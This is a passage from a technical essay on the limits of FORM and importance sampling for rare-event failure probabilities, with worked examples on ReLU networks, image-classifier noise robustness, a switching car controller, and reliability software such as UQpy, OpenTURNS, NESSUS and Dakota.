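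The formula also shows that FORM's overestimate at a corner grows as failures become rarer. If the failure region moves outwards without changing shape, every λᵢ grows in proportion to β, so P contains a factor 1/βᵐ, while the FORM estimate contains only 1/β. For two detectors, FORM overestimates P by a factor of 5.8 at β = 4 and 10.5 at β = 8.

The condition that all the λᵢ are positive identifies the pieces that matter. *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (2016) calls it the Savage condition and notes that when it does not hold, some variables become irrelevant in the limit. Suppose failure requires X₁ > 4 and X₂ > 1, where both variables are standard normal with correlation 0.5. When X₁ is 4, X₂ is typically around 2, so X₂ > 1 usually holds already. The nearest failure point lies on the surface X₁ = 4, away from the corner, and the second condition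 lowers the failure probability by only about a tenth.

However, the formula can be inaccurate at realistic values of β. The table shows the factor by which each estimate is too high in the examples above.

| Failure region at β = 4 | FORM | Savage's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kink with κ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Two detectors | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Four detectors | 118 | 2.0 |
| Sixteen detectors | 2×10⁸ | 860 |

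For the shallow kink, the formula is worse than FORM. As κ approaches zero, the surface flattens and FORM becomes exact, but the formula's estimate grows without limit. This happens because the cone becomes almost as wide as the half-space, and the formula omits the factor that keeps the integral finite. With 16 detectors, the formula is inaccurate because it assumes that the λᵢ are large, and each is only 1.

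The multivariate normal integral avoids both problems. It gives the probability that several correlated normal variables all exceed their thresholds, and it is exact when the failure region is an intersection of half-spaces, as in all four rows. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) uses it for failures that require several components to fail together. The method linearises each component's surface at the joint design point, the nearest point at which all of them fail, and evaluates the integral instead of Φ(−β). According to the same paper, the integral becomes cumbersome as the number of components grows. For a network, the difficulty depends on how many pieces meet at u\*, which may be far fewer than the total.

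### Evidence from image classifiers

Engineers have begun to apply FORM to trained networks, mostly to estimate how often random noise changes the label a network gives an image. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) treats this as a reliability problem in which the noise is generated from standard normal variables and failure occurs when another class's score reaches the original class's score.

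The first test compares four sampling methods over 200 repetitions on a linear function with true failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The two methods that use gradients did better, most clearly at 10⁻¹². This is a useful check on the samplers, but it doesn't test how they handle corners, because a linear function has none.

Tit and Furon (2024) come closer to the question in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. Their method decides where to centre the samples using adversarial attacks, which search for small image changes that make the classifier fail. They compare it with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling distribution in stages. In tests on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they report accurate estimates for a variety of models.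 They also acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attacks work and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. In the doctoral thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, Tit (2024) also reports difficulties in applying traditional reliability methods to high-dimensional data.

Comparing FORM's final estimates with sampling on trained classifiers cannot show how much of FORM's error comes from corners, because several errors act at once and may cancel. Suppose the surface has a right-angled corner at distance 4, where the true probability is 5.47×10⁻⁶, and the attack returns a failure point 10% too far out, at 4.4. FORM then gives Φ(−4.4) = 5.41×10⁻⁶, which is within about 1% of the true probability even though both the distance and the shape of the surface are wrong.

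If FORM underestimates the failure probability even though the nearest point was located correctly, the cause must be something other than a corner. If it overestimates the probability, the cause may be a corner, nearby kinks or ordinary curvature.

Existing software allows a more targeted experiment. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a package for testing classifiers under noise, implements both FORM and importance sampling, and finds the nearest failure point, u\*, by a Newton search or an adversarial attack. A few hundred samples centred on u\* mostly reveal the failure region near that point, so their disagreement with FORM measures the local error and largely leaves out distant failure points. With Gaussian noise, a ReLU classifier keeps its flat pieces in standard normal space, so any local error must come from kinks. With uniform noise, which the package also offers, the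 transformation to normal variables bends the pieces, so curvature can contribute to the error too. The analyst could then compute the multivariate normal integral for the pieces that meet at u\*. If it matches the local sampling estimate, the corner explains the error; otherwise, kinks further along the surface must contribute.

### Whether many small kinks act like a smooth surface

The usual conditions for Φ(−β), given in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), are that the failure surface is differentiable and almost linear in standard normal space. Some researchers would expect only near-linearity to matter in practice, and corners to have little effect, because a network has so many slight kinks that random noise averages over them and the surface behaves as if it were smooth.

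Some evidence supports near-linearity. Tit and colleagues cite Franceschi and colleagues (2018), who found that a random perturbation must typically be larger than an adversarial one by a factor of order √d to change a classifier's label, where d is the number of inputs (√d is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image). A flat surface produces this scaling because only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points towards the surface. But such evidence is too coarse to determine the size of the FORM error, because at β = 4 a 10% error in distance changes the failure probability by a factor of five or six, as much as a right-angled corner does.

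The βκ test is more precise. Suppose the surface bends away from the origin with an average curvature of 0.1, through kinks spaced 0.11 apart, roughly the size of the pieces in the 64-neuron network with five inputs described earlier. Each kink changes the slope by 0.011, or 0.0055 on either side, so t is 0.022 at β = 4. A single kink then lowers the failure probability by less than 2%. Together, the kinks multiply the failure probability by about 0.85, almost the same as a smooth surface of curvature 0.1 would, so treating the surface as smooth is right in this case.

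Suppose all the turning within one unit of u\* is instead concentrated in a single kink at u\*. The slope changes by 0.2 in total, so κ is 0.1 and the factor falls to 0.73. The difference from the smooth surface is modest in one direction, but in ten directions FORM is about 27 times too high with the kinks, compared with about five times for the smooth surface.

Even when the smooth view gives the right probability, calculations at u\* can go wrong, because the nearest failure point is far more likely than a random point to lie on a kink. At the nearest point, the sideways coordinate plus β times the slope of the surface must be approximately zero. Across one piece and one kink in this example, that sum rises gradually by 0.11 and then jumps by 4 × 0.011 = 0.044. If the kinks are equally likely to start anywhere, the zero therefore falls on a kink in 0.044/0.154 = 29% of cases. With ten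 independent directions of this kind, the nearest point lies on at least one kink 97% of the time.

Finite differences with a step of 0.001 would then give a curvature of 11 in a direction with a kink at u\* and zero in a direction without one, although the effective value is 0.1. A step of about 1 recovers that value. SORM can therefore still work for a network with many fine kinks if the analyst measures curvature over the range of the noise instead of using exact derivatives.

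## Several failure points at nearly the same distance

Failure points elsewhere make the FORM estimate too low, the opposite of the error caused by a corner at the nearest failure point. In a constructed example, a system with 100 inputs fails if any of them exceeds 4 in absolute value. Its limit state function is g(u) = 4 − max|uᵢ|, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The failure surface is a 100-dimensional cube, and each of its 200 faces has a failure point at distance 4 from the origin. FORM counts only one of these points and gives 3.17×10⁻⁵. The true probability is 1 − (1 − 2Φ(−4))¹⁰⁰ = 6.3×10⁻³, about 200 times higher.

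The error cannot be detected at the point itself, because the surface there is flat, the nearest kink is 4 units away sideways, and there is no curvature for SORM to correct.

### Why flat pieces have so many nearest points

Suppose two flat pieces of a failure surface meet at a kink, and crossing either one causes failure. Their planes lie at distances β₁ and β₂ from the origin, with an angle θ between their normals. The point on each plane nearest the origin is on the failure surface unless it lies beyond the other plane. Both points are on the failure surface if cos θ is no larger than the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger.

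When the two planes are equally far from the origin, each keeps a nearest point however slight the turn between them. With a turn of 10°, planes at distances 4 and 4.06 each keep one, and with a turn of 45°, planes at 4 and 5.66 do. In two dimensions, a smooth surface can have two locally nearest points only if, somewhere between them, it bends at least as tightly as a circle centered on the origin. A kink can meet this condition even where the surface bends only slightly on average, because all the turning happens at one point.

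The number of points overstates the error when their half-spaces overlap. For two points at distance 4, the failure probability is only 29% above the FORM estimate if their directions from the origin differ by 10°, but 92% above it at 45° and double it at 90°. More distant points also add less to the failure probability. A half-space at distance 4.5 has about a ninth of the probability of one at 4, so it takes roughly ten separate points at 4.5 to add as much as the nearest point, and about 110 at distance 5.

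### What β alone guarantees

No failure occurs closer to the origin than β. The failure probability is therefore at most the chance that a random point falls outside the ball of radius β. For n standard normal inputs, the squared distance from the origin follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which gives these upper limits for β = 4:

| Inputs | Highest possible failure probability |
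|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3×10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 3.4×10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 3.0×10⁻³ |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.45 |
| 100 | practically 1 |

The limit rises so steeply because random points tend to lie farther from the origin as inputs are added. With 16 inputs, their average squared distance is 16, so a typical random point is about as far from the origin as the nearest failure point. A system can come close to the limit only if it fails in almost every direction, and a ReLU network with enough flat pieces around the ball can do that.

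The lower limit is zero because the failure region behind the nearest point can be arbitrarily narrow. So with 16 inputs, β = 4 is compatible with any failure probability between zero and 0.45, but FORM returns 3.17×10⁻⁵ in every case.

### Dominating points

An analyst needs a list of points to account for the whole failure region. For a failure point a, let H(a) be FORM's half-space at a, given by a·(u − a) ≥ 0. A set of failure points is a dominating set if every failure point lies in H(a) for at least one member a, and removing any member would make this false. Its members are called dominating points. Every point in H(a) is at least as far from the origin as a, so each dominating point is the nearest failure point in its half-space.

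A convex failure region has one dominating point, the point nearest the origin. Bai and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate a function with two peaks and counted an output of 8 or more as a failure, which produced two separate failure regions. The dominating points are (0.11, 4.16) and (4.19, 3.59), at distances 4.16 and 5.51 from the origin. FORM uses only the closer one, a₁. The dot product of the two points is 15.4, less than |a₁|² = 17.3, so the farther point lies outside H(a₁) and a list containing only a₁ is incomplete. Bai and colleagues also report 217 dominating points for a small classifier.

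A dominating point need not be locally nearest in the whole failure region, and a region can have more than one dominating set, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. Suppose the failure surface follows the line u₂ = 4 up to u₁ = 3, then falls by half a unit for each unit of u₁, with failure above it. The nearest point is (0, 4), but its half-space, u₂ ≥ 4, misses the part of the failure region below that line. Adding (3, 4) to the dominating set covers the rest. A search for locally nearest points would never stop at (3, 4), because the points just to its left are closer to the origin. Omitting it matters little here, since the part below the line adds less than 1% to the failure probability, but in general even a perfect list of locally nearest points may not cover the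 region.

### How importance sampling hides the error

Suppose a system with one input u fails when u ≥ 4 or u ≤ −3, and its two safety margins are in different units, so that g(u) = min(4 − u, 10(u + 3)). At the origin the margins are 4 and 30. The FORM search follows the smaller margin and reaches u = 4 in one step, missing the closer failure point at −3. FORM therefore gives a failure probability of 3.17×10⁻⁵. The true probability is Φ(−4) + Φ(−3) = 1.38×10⁻³, about 44 times higher.

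The check appears to confirm the wrong answer. If the analyst draws 10,000 samples from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half of them fail, and the estimate settles near 3.2×10⁻⁵ with a reported standard error of about 2%. A sample reaches the failure region on the other side only if it falls at least seven standard deviations below the centre, and the chance that any of the 10,000 does so is about 10⁻⁸.

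Theorem 2 of *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is a general version of this result. The system fails at X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where X is standard normal and k is between 0 and 3 (the example above has γ = 4 and k = 0.75). The samples come from a normal distribution centred on γ. As γ grows, the variance of the estimator relative to the squared failure probability grows exponentially. But if the number of samples grows only as a power of γ, the estimate concentrates around Φ(−γ), the probability of the right-hand failure region alone.

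*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same work, also shows that the relative error computed from the samples is very unlikely to be much larger than it would be if the left-hand side did not exist. The sample variance is computed from the same samples that missed the left-hand side, so it cannot reveal that anything is missing.

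This is consistent with an unbiased estimator. In the example, a sample at −3 or below has an average weight of about a billion. If the analyst repeated the run of 10,000 samples many times, about one repetition in 78 million would contain such a sample and return a probability estimate of around 100,000. The others would return about 3.2×10⁻⁵. The average over all repetitions is exactly 1.38×10⁻³, although no single repetition returns a value close to it.

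The true variance includes those rare repetitions, so importance sampling centered at 4 needs about 4×10¹⁴ runs for a standard error of 10%, compared with about 72,000 for plain random sampling.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, had already shown that importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling. In their examples, sampling from the distribution that large deviation theory recommends gives an estimator whose variance shrinks more slowly than the plain estimator's, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In each example, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The paper's remedy gives explicit weight to the less likely ways.

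*Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addresses these counterexamples with mixtures of sampling distributions. In structural reliability, *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points* (Au, Papadimitriou and Beck) likewise uses several design points instead of one. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If half the samples in the example come from around 4 and half from around −3, about 740 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%, but the analyst has to know about the failure point at −3 to sample this way.

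*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes how an estimator with a poor centre and too few samples estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the failure event, here u ≥ 4. The number of samples it needs is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy, which measures how far the sampling distribution is from the distribution of the inputs given failure. In the example, this is about 5×10¹¹ samples.

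The same error appears when software chooses the centre of the sampling distribution. In a two-dimensional test with two dominating points, Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution, which settled on one of the two points. The resulting estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Using a mixture of two normal distributions corrected this. Estimates from a form of subset simulation were also too low, by 30 to 40%.

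They then estimated how often an automated car crashes into the car ahead when the lead car's acceleration varies randomly, a problem with 15 inputs. The version with a single normal distribution gave lower estimates than the version with a mixture of 64. The true probability is unknown, so this is indirect evidence of the same error.

### When a missed point does little harm

Bai and colleagues argued in 2021 that variance is too strict a test. If almost no run contains one of the rare samples with a huge weight, those samples cannot distort the estimate, and the only error is the probability left out. Moving the left-hand side of the example, with all samples again centred on 4, shows the limits of this argument.

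| Left side fails below | True probability | Estimate too low by a factor of | Chance that any of 10,000 samples lands there | Runs needed for 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.28×10⁻² | 720 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 2×10¹² |
| −3 | 1.38×10⁻³ | 44 | 1×10⁻⁸ | 4×10¹⁴ |
| −4 | 6.33×10⁻⁵ | 2 | 6×10⁻¹² | 1×10¹⁷ |
| −5 | 3.20×10⁻⁵ | 1.01 | 1×10⁻¹⁵ | 1×10¹⁷ |

The estimator is useless in every row if judged by its variance, but in the last row almost every run is within a few percent of the right answer. The variance becomes harmless only when the left side starts beyond −12, three times γ, which is why Arief and colleagues' theorem requires k < 3.

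Bai and colleagues prove that, in the limit of ever rarer failures, sampling around the nearest point alone gives an estimate arbitrarily close to the true probability with high confidence. This holds if the nearest point is unique, the number of dominating points is finite and the number of samples does not grow exponentially.

Their experiments support this. In an example from Glasserman and Wang, failure means that a sum of random terms is too large or too small. The variance of an estimator that samples only for sums that are too large grows without limit, but with 10,000 samples it did about as well as one that samples for both, because sums that are too small contribute less than 1% of the failure probability. They also tested a small ReLU classifier for handwritten digits with more than 100 dominating points. Estimates using 1 to 41 centres were almost the same, and they matched plain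 sampling with ten million runs wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate.

A third experiment shows that a missed point can also be harmless because it is close to the sampling centre. A ten-step random walk fails if it ever crosses a threshold, and the problem has ten dominating points. In the rarest setting, about 15% of the failure probability lies outside the nearest point's half-space. Sampling around that point alone still gave an estimated failure probability of 9.15×10⁻⁸, compared with 9.23×10⁻⁸ using all ten centres, because about 39 in every 10,000 samples were failures outside that half-space.

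The 100-input cube is an intermediate case. Of 10,000 samples centred on one face, about 63 fail because some other input exceeds 4. Most of these get tiny weights, and the estimate from a typical run is roughly ten times too low. But a single sample usually supplies more than half of the total, so the reported error is large, which warns the analyst. The method is more dangerous when the samples almost never reach a region that holds much of the failure probability.

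There are two reasons not to rely on the theorem for a learned system. First, it assumes that the analyst has found the nearest point, and in the rows for −2 and −3 the search has missed it. Second, it describes a limit that may be far from any practical probability. Suppose one face of the cube is at distance 4 and the other 199 are at 4.2. The nearest point is unique, but the other faces together hold about 84 times as much probability as the nearest face. If the input noise shrinks, all distances grow in proportion and the nearest face gradually comes to hold most of the probability, but the other faces' combined probability falls to a tenth of the nearest face's only when the failure probability is below 10⁻³³. Bai and colleagues themselves call the older, variance-based criteria safer wherever finding all the dominating points is feasible.

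### Restarting the search

On the cube, restarting the search from random points is a good way to detect multiple failure points. Each search moves to the face corresponding to its starting point's largest coordinate, so all 200 points are equally likely, and ten starts will usually find nine or ten different ones. Finding all 200 takes about 1,200 starts on average, but ten different points at the same distance are enough to show that the FORM estimate is too low.

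Restarts do much worse when few starting points lead to the missing failure point. With g(u) = min(4 − u, 10(u + 3)), a search reaches −3 only if it starts below −2.36, and a standard normal start falls there 0.9% of the time. The probability that every start misses −3 is 91% with ten starts and 40% with a hundred. If the factor of 10 were 1, even a search from the origin would reach −3, although the failure region would be the same.

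Repeated agreement between searches limits the share of starting points that could lead to an unknown failure point, but not the failure probability around that point. If 1,000 independent starts all end at known points, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of starts lead anywhere else. In the example, 0.9% of the starts lead to the side that accounts for 98% of the failure probability.

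In a feature request titled *Multiple design points*, Betz records an example in which a search from the mean finds the wrong point, and asks for a check that doesn't depend only on random starts. The request refers to a 1998 paper by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian. Their method adds a bulge to g around each point found, which pushes the failure surface outwards there, and then searches again. This is more systematic than random restarts, but it also stops when a search finds no new point.

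Searches alone cannot show that every failure point has been found, however many are run. Each search evaluates g at finitely many inputs, and another function could match g at all of them but have an additional failure point between them. Ruling this out requires more information, such as the network's weights or a limit on how fast g can change.

Plain random sampling can at least expose a large error when failures are not too rare. In the two-sided example, 10,000 plain samples would contain about 14 failures, compared with the 0.3 expected from the estimate of 3.2×10⁻⁵. The number of samples needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. Ruling out that an estimate of 10⁻⁸ is ten times too low would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

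## Jumps, thin failure regions and zero gradients

Restarting a search finds a missed failure point only if some starting points lead to it. If the limit state function has a jump, there may be no such starting points.

### A controller that switches actions

In a constructed example, a car follows another car. The first input, u₁, measures how hard the car ahead brakes, and the second, u₂, is the error of the distance sensor. Both are standard normal. When the sensor error reaches 3, the controller stops braking and tries to steer around the car ahead, which leaves a smaller safety margin:

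g(u) = 5 − u₁ if u₂ < 3, and 2 − u₁ if u₂ ≥ 3.

At the origin, g is 5 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step of the search leads to (5, 0), where g is zero and the search stays. FORM therefore gives β = 5 and a failure probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷. The true probability is Φ(−2)Φ(−3) + Φ(−5)[1 − Φ(−3)] = 3.1×10⁻⁵, about 108 times higher. Sensor errors of 3 or more account for 99% of the true probability.

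Restarting the search from other points cannot correct this. The gradient has no component along u₂ anywhere, so the first step always sets u₂ to zero. A search that starts with u₂ ≥ 3 moves to (2, 0), where the controller brakes again and g is 3, and then to (5, 0). The nearest failure point is (2, 3), at distance 3.61 from the origin. Even a search that starts there ends at (5, 0).

The failure region has a right-angled corner at the correct point, (2, 3), so FORM would give a failure probability of 1.6×10⁻⁴ there, five times too high. This error would be moderate and on the safe side.

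The error at (5, 0) can be arbitrarily large. If 5 is replaced by 8 in the formula for g, the FORM estimate is 6.2×10⁻¹⁶, while the true probability is still 3.1×10⁻⁵, about 50 billion times higher. Each improvement to the braking mode lowers the FORM estimate but hardly changes how often the car crashes.

The surface is flat around (5, 0), and the jump is three units to the side. As the section on corners showed, a bend away from the origin at that distance can remove at most Φ(−3), or 0.13%, of the half-space's probability. That limit doesn't apply to a bend towards the origin, and here the part beyond the jump adds 107 times the half-space's probability.

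### Checks that accept the wrong point

Some reliability programs use different convergence tests from the ones on β, u and g that Marelli and colleagues list. The University of British Columbia's lecture slides, *Slides on FOSM and FORM* (2024), give tests on g and on the part of u that does not lie along the gradient. Bourinet (2010), in *FERUM 4.1 User's Guide*, sets a tolerance of 0.001 for each of these two. UQpy, an open-source Python package, tests the changes in u, β and the gradient, but not g. The table applies the tests to the point where the search ends and to the true nearest point.

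| Quantity that should be near zero | At (5, 0) | At (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the next point of the search | 0 | 3 |
| g, relative to its value at the origin | 0 | 0 |
| Part of u not along the gradient | 0 | 3 |
| Change in the gradient at the next step | 0 | 0 |

The wrong point passes all the tests, which check the conditions for a nearest point on a smooth surface. The correct point, (2, 3), fails two of them because the surface is not smooth there.

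Importance sampling centred on (5, 0) gives only weak evidence that the FORM value is wrong. In a typical run of 10,000 samples, about seven failures have u₂ above 3 and u₁ below 5. They raise the estimate to roughly 2×10⁻⁶, several times the FORM value, and a single sample usually contributes more than half of it. The estimate is still only about one-fifteenth of the true value, and a run of 300 samples would probably contain no such failure. This method needs 13 million samples to reach a standard error of 10%, four times as many as plain random sampling.

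A more direct check is to look for failures closer to the origin than β, where none should exist. Southwest Research Institute's *NESSUS Theoretical Manual* (2012) describes a sampling method that normally draws only points farther out than β. To test whether β is correct, it suggests reducing the radius, for example by 10%. In the example, this reduces the radius from 5 to 4.5, and about six of every 100 samples are failures at a distance below 5, though one would be enough to refute the result. The manual warns that sampling outside a sphere becomes less efficient as inputs are added. With 20 inputs, 44% of all random points are farther out than 4.5, so the method is hardly better than plain sampling.

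OpenTURNS's *Strong Maximum Test* instead places random points on a sphere whose radius is somewhat larger than β and lists the failures that lie outside FORM's half-space. The user chooses how much less likely than u\* a failure point must be before the test can ignore it. If that limit is one hundredth and the radius is 6.7, a typical value for β = 5, the test needs only 26 points in two dimensions for a nominal 99% chance of detecting another failure region. The actual chance in the example is about 90%. The calculation assumes that the failure region is a half-plane, but the quarter-plane beyond (2, 3) covers less of the circle.

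The number of points this test needs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. OpenTURNS gives 397 points for five inputs at the same settings, and the same formula gives about 21,000 for ten and 39 million for 20, by which point plain random sampling would need less computation.

If the test finds failures with strongly negative g, OpenTURNS recommends restarting the search from them. In the example, every such restart returns to (5, 0). A method that uses only whether each point fails does better. From a detected failure such as (4, 5.4), the analyst can reduce u₁ until the failure disappears, then do the same with u₂, and reach (2, 3) in about a dozen runs per coordinate.

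The check that takes the least computation uses a record of which action the controller chose in each simulation. From this record, the analyst can see that every run of the search from the origin used braking and none tested steering. The analyst can then treat the two actions as separate failure modes, each with its own margin and range of u₂. Failure under steering requires both u₁ ≥ 2 and u₂ ≥ 3, and the multivariate normal integral gives its probability as Φ(−2)Φ(−3) = 3.07×10⁻⁵. The calculation must include the range of u₂, because FORM on the steering margin alone would give Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

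### Finite differences across a jump

Automatic differentiation does not detect the jump and returns the gradient (−1, 0) on both sides. Finite differences can detect it, but the slope depends on the step size. g drops by 3 as u₂ reaches 3, so a difference over a step h that crosses the jump gives a slope of −3/h. With UQpy's default step of 0.01, the slope is −300. FERUM's recommended steps of 0.001 standard deviations for simple functions and 0.02 for finite-element models give slopes of −3,000 and −150.

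The next table shows where the search goes from the true nearest point, (2, 3), if it estimates the slope along u₂ using a point a distance h below it.

| Step h | Slope along u₂ | Next point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | (2, 3) |
| 0.1 | −30 | (0.10, 3.06) |
| 0.01 | −300 | (0.01, 3.01) |
| 0.001 | −3,000 | (0.001, 3.001) |

With the three smaller finite-difference steps, the next search point is safe, with g close to 2. The search soon moves far enough from the jump that the difference no longer crosses it, and then returns to (5, 0). A step of 2 keeps the search at (2, 3) only because the estimated slope of −1.5 happens to make the gradient parallel to the line from the origin to that point. If the jump were twice as large, it would take a step of 4 to keep the search there. At a kink, unlike at a jump, the estimated slope stays bounded as the step shrinks, and only the estimated curvature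 grows.

A very steep slope also makes failure look closer than it is. The search estimates the remaining distance to the failure surface as g/|∇g|. At (0.01, 3.01) this estimate is 0.007, although the nearest failure is almost two units away. The estimate goes to zero as h shrinks, so a program that stopped as soon as its steps became small could accept a safe point, which is a good reason to test g as well.

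### Thin failure regions

The controller example violates the assumption that only one nearest point matters. A jump or a narrow dip in g can also violate the assumption that failure fills the space behind the surface. Suppose a system fails only when u₁ lies between 2 and 2.001. The nearest failure point is at distance 2, so FORM estimates a failure probability of 0.023, but the true probability is 5.4×10⁻⁵, or about one input in 18,500. If g is the distance to this strip, the search finds the nearest failure point in one step.

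The table shows how many times too high FORM is for strips of different thickness.

| Thickness | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 420 | 240 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The error is smaller at β = 4 because the density falls faster there, so a larger share of the half-space's probability lies just behind the surface.

This error is easy to detect. One extra run slightly farther out in the same direction, at u₁ = 2.5, gives a safe result where FORM predicts failure. Importance sampling centred on u\* also reveals the error, because about half the samples should fail but only four in 10,000 do.

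With many inputs, FORM can also greatly overestimate the probability of a failure region that is not thin. Suppose the failure region is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the centre of its nearest face is at distance 2 from the origin. To land in the cube, a random input must be within 0.5 of that centre in each of the nine directions parallel to the face. The failure probability is 3.8×10⁻⁶, and FORM's estimate is about 6,000 times too high.

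Image classifiers might have failure regions of this kind. If the errors that adversarial attacks find were isolated pockets, the distance to the nearest one would be a poor guide to how often random noise causes an error. Conventional verification checks whether any input in a region violates a requirement. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) instead estimates the probability of a violation under a chosen input distribution. A verifier would correctly report a violation for the strip between 2 and 2.001, but it would report the same for a half-space with over 400 times the strip's probability.

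Evidence suggests that isolated pockets are not the usual case, at least for random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the FORM relation in reverse. If the errors fill a half-space and noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error should be at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is 0.23 for μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. For most test images, attacks found errors close to the predicted distance.

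This comparison covers only error rates high enough to measure by sampling, and it is only a rough test of FORM. At an error rate of 1%, a 10% error in the distance changes the predicted rate by a factor of about two. The comparison does make it unlikely that FORM's estimates are wrong by a factor of thousands for most of the images tested.

A theorem in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) also explains why nearby errors don't imply isolated pockets. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the error region of a given size that is farthest from them on average is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a plane. The paper compared trained networks with this optimum, estimating the error rate from a million random inputs and the average distance from attacks started at 100 random points. Some networks came so close that measurement noise made them appear slightly better than the theorem allows.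 However, the theorem is about an average over all inputs, while FORM measures distance from one centre, so the theorem doesn't limit FORM's error for a particular image.

Small failure regions are also a problem for other methods. In *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, Vořechovský warns that his method, which needs only pass or fail results, can enclose a small failure region between safe points and count it as safe. He assumes that failures are not scattered over many tiny closed regions.

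### Flat regions

A pass-or-fail limit state function has zero gradient, so the search formula becomes 0/0, as it does at the origin in the two-ReLU example. If the software reports the problem, the user gets no estimate rather than a wrong one.

UQpy's source code divides the gradient by its length without checking for zero, and it turns off Python's warnings. A zero gradient therefore fills the calculation with "not a number" values without a warning. The code includes a message for searches that fail to converge within 100 steps, but the message never appears because it requires the step counter to exceed 100, and the loop stops at 100. The code then stores the last values as if the search had succeeded. For a flat function, the stored probability is "not a number", which a user will notice. The search in the section on corners that cycled between two safe points is more dangerous, because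 the code would store its last β and the resulting failure probability, which is far too high.

Zero gradients also arise when designers optimise a system subject to a limit on its failure probability. They often estimate the probability by counting failures in a fixed set of samples. A small change to the design usually leaves the count unchanged, so the estimate's gradient is zero, as *S-BORM* (2022) points out. Where a sample lies exactly on the failure surface, the gradient is undefined.

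An almost flat function, such as the tanh example in the first section, sends the search far past the failure surface. With one input, g(u) = tanh(4 − u), and the remaining distance is z = 4 − u. The search divides the value, tanh z, by the slope, 1 − tanh²z, so the length of its step is

tanh z / (1 − tanh²z) = sinh z · cosh z = ½ sinh 2z.

From the origin, z is 4, which gives the earlier step of ½ sinh 8 = 745.

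For small z the step is close to z, the correct length, but it grows exponentially with distance. A step from z = 2 has length 13.6 and one from z = 5 has length 5,507. The search converges only if each step brings it closer to the surface, which requires sinh 2z < 4z, or z below about 1.09. Starting from the origin, it therefore works only when the failure probability is above Φ(−1.09), about 14%, and a few hundred random samples would be enough to estimate a probability that large.

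Limiting the length of each step can prevent the overshoot, but it does not help if the slope is zero at the start. For example, tanh(5(4 − u)) is steeper but has the same failure surface. Its argument at the origin is 20, and tanh(20) is exactly 1 in double precision, so the computed gradient is zero and a gradient-based search cannot leave the origin.

### What the software documentation says

Developers of reliability software know about these problems. Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)* says that a gradient-based search needs a continuous, sufficiently smooth limit state function and a unique design point. The NESSUS documentation for its FORM tool advises against using it with discrete variables or responses. *Reliability Methods*, the theory chapter for Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota toolkit, refers to "well-known failure mechanisms" and explains that a search may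 stall on a nonsmooth function because the gradients are inaccurate.

Most of these warnings concern searches that fail visibly. AGI's *Method Selection Wizard*, which helps users of an engineering package choose among the NESSUS methods, asks whether the response varies smoothly. It warns that if the response does not, derivative-based methods may be unreliable and may take longer to converge. For problems that do not converge, Southwest Research Institute recommends other methods, with plain sampling as the last resort. The controller example does not fail visibly, because its search converges in a single step. Users would catch the error if they followed the manual's more general advice to check approximate results with a more accurate method for any new type of limit state function.

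FORM can also become less accurate as failures become rarer, contrary to the general claim that it improves. If all the controller's distances double, so that the limits are 10, 4 and 6 instead of 5, 2 and 3, the estimate from the search goes from 108 times too low to about four billion times too low. Even at the correct nearest point, FORM's overestimate rises from a factor of five to a factor of nine. Ansys says that the inaccuracy caused by a nonlinear surface diminishes to some extent with distance. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, describes FORM as asymptotically exact, but also says that no measure of its error is available and lists non-differentiable material laws among the remaining challenges.

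Sources disagree about what to use instead. Dakota's documentation recommends efficient global reliability analysis, which fits a smooth statistical surrogate to the limit state function and chooses new runs near the estimated failure surface. This method doesn't need accurate gradients and can find several failure points. But *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* argues that most surrogate methods also rely on continuous, smooth outputs, and that many approximation methods fail completely when the output jumps or takes only a few values. Both positions are plausible for different functions, because a smooth surrogate can closely reproduce a shallow kink but must either blur a jump or oscillate around it.

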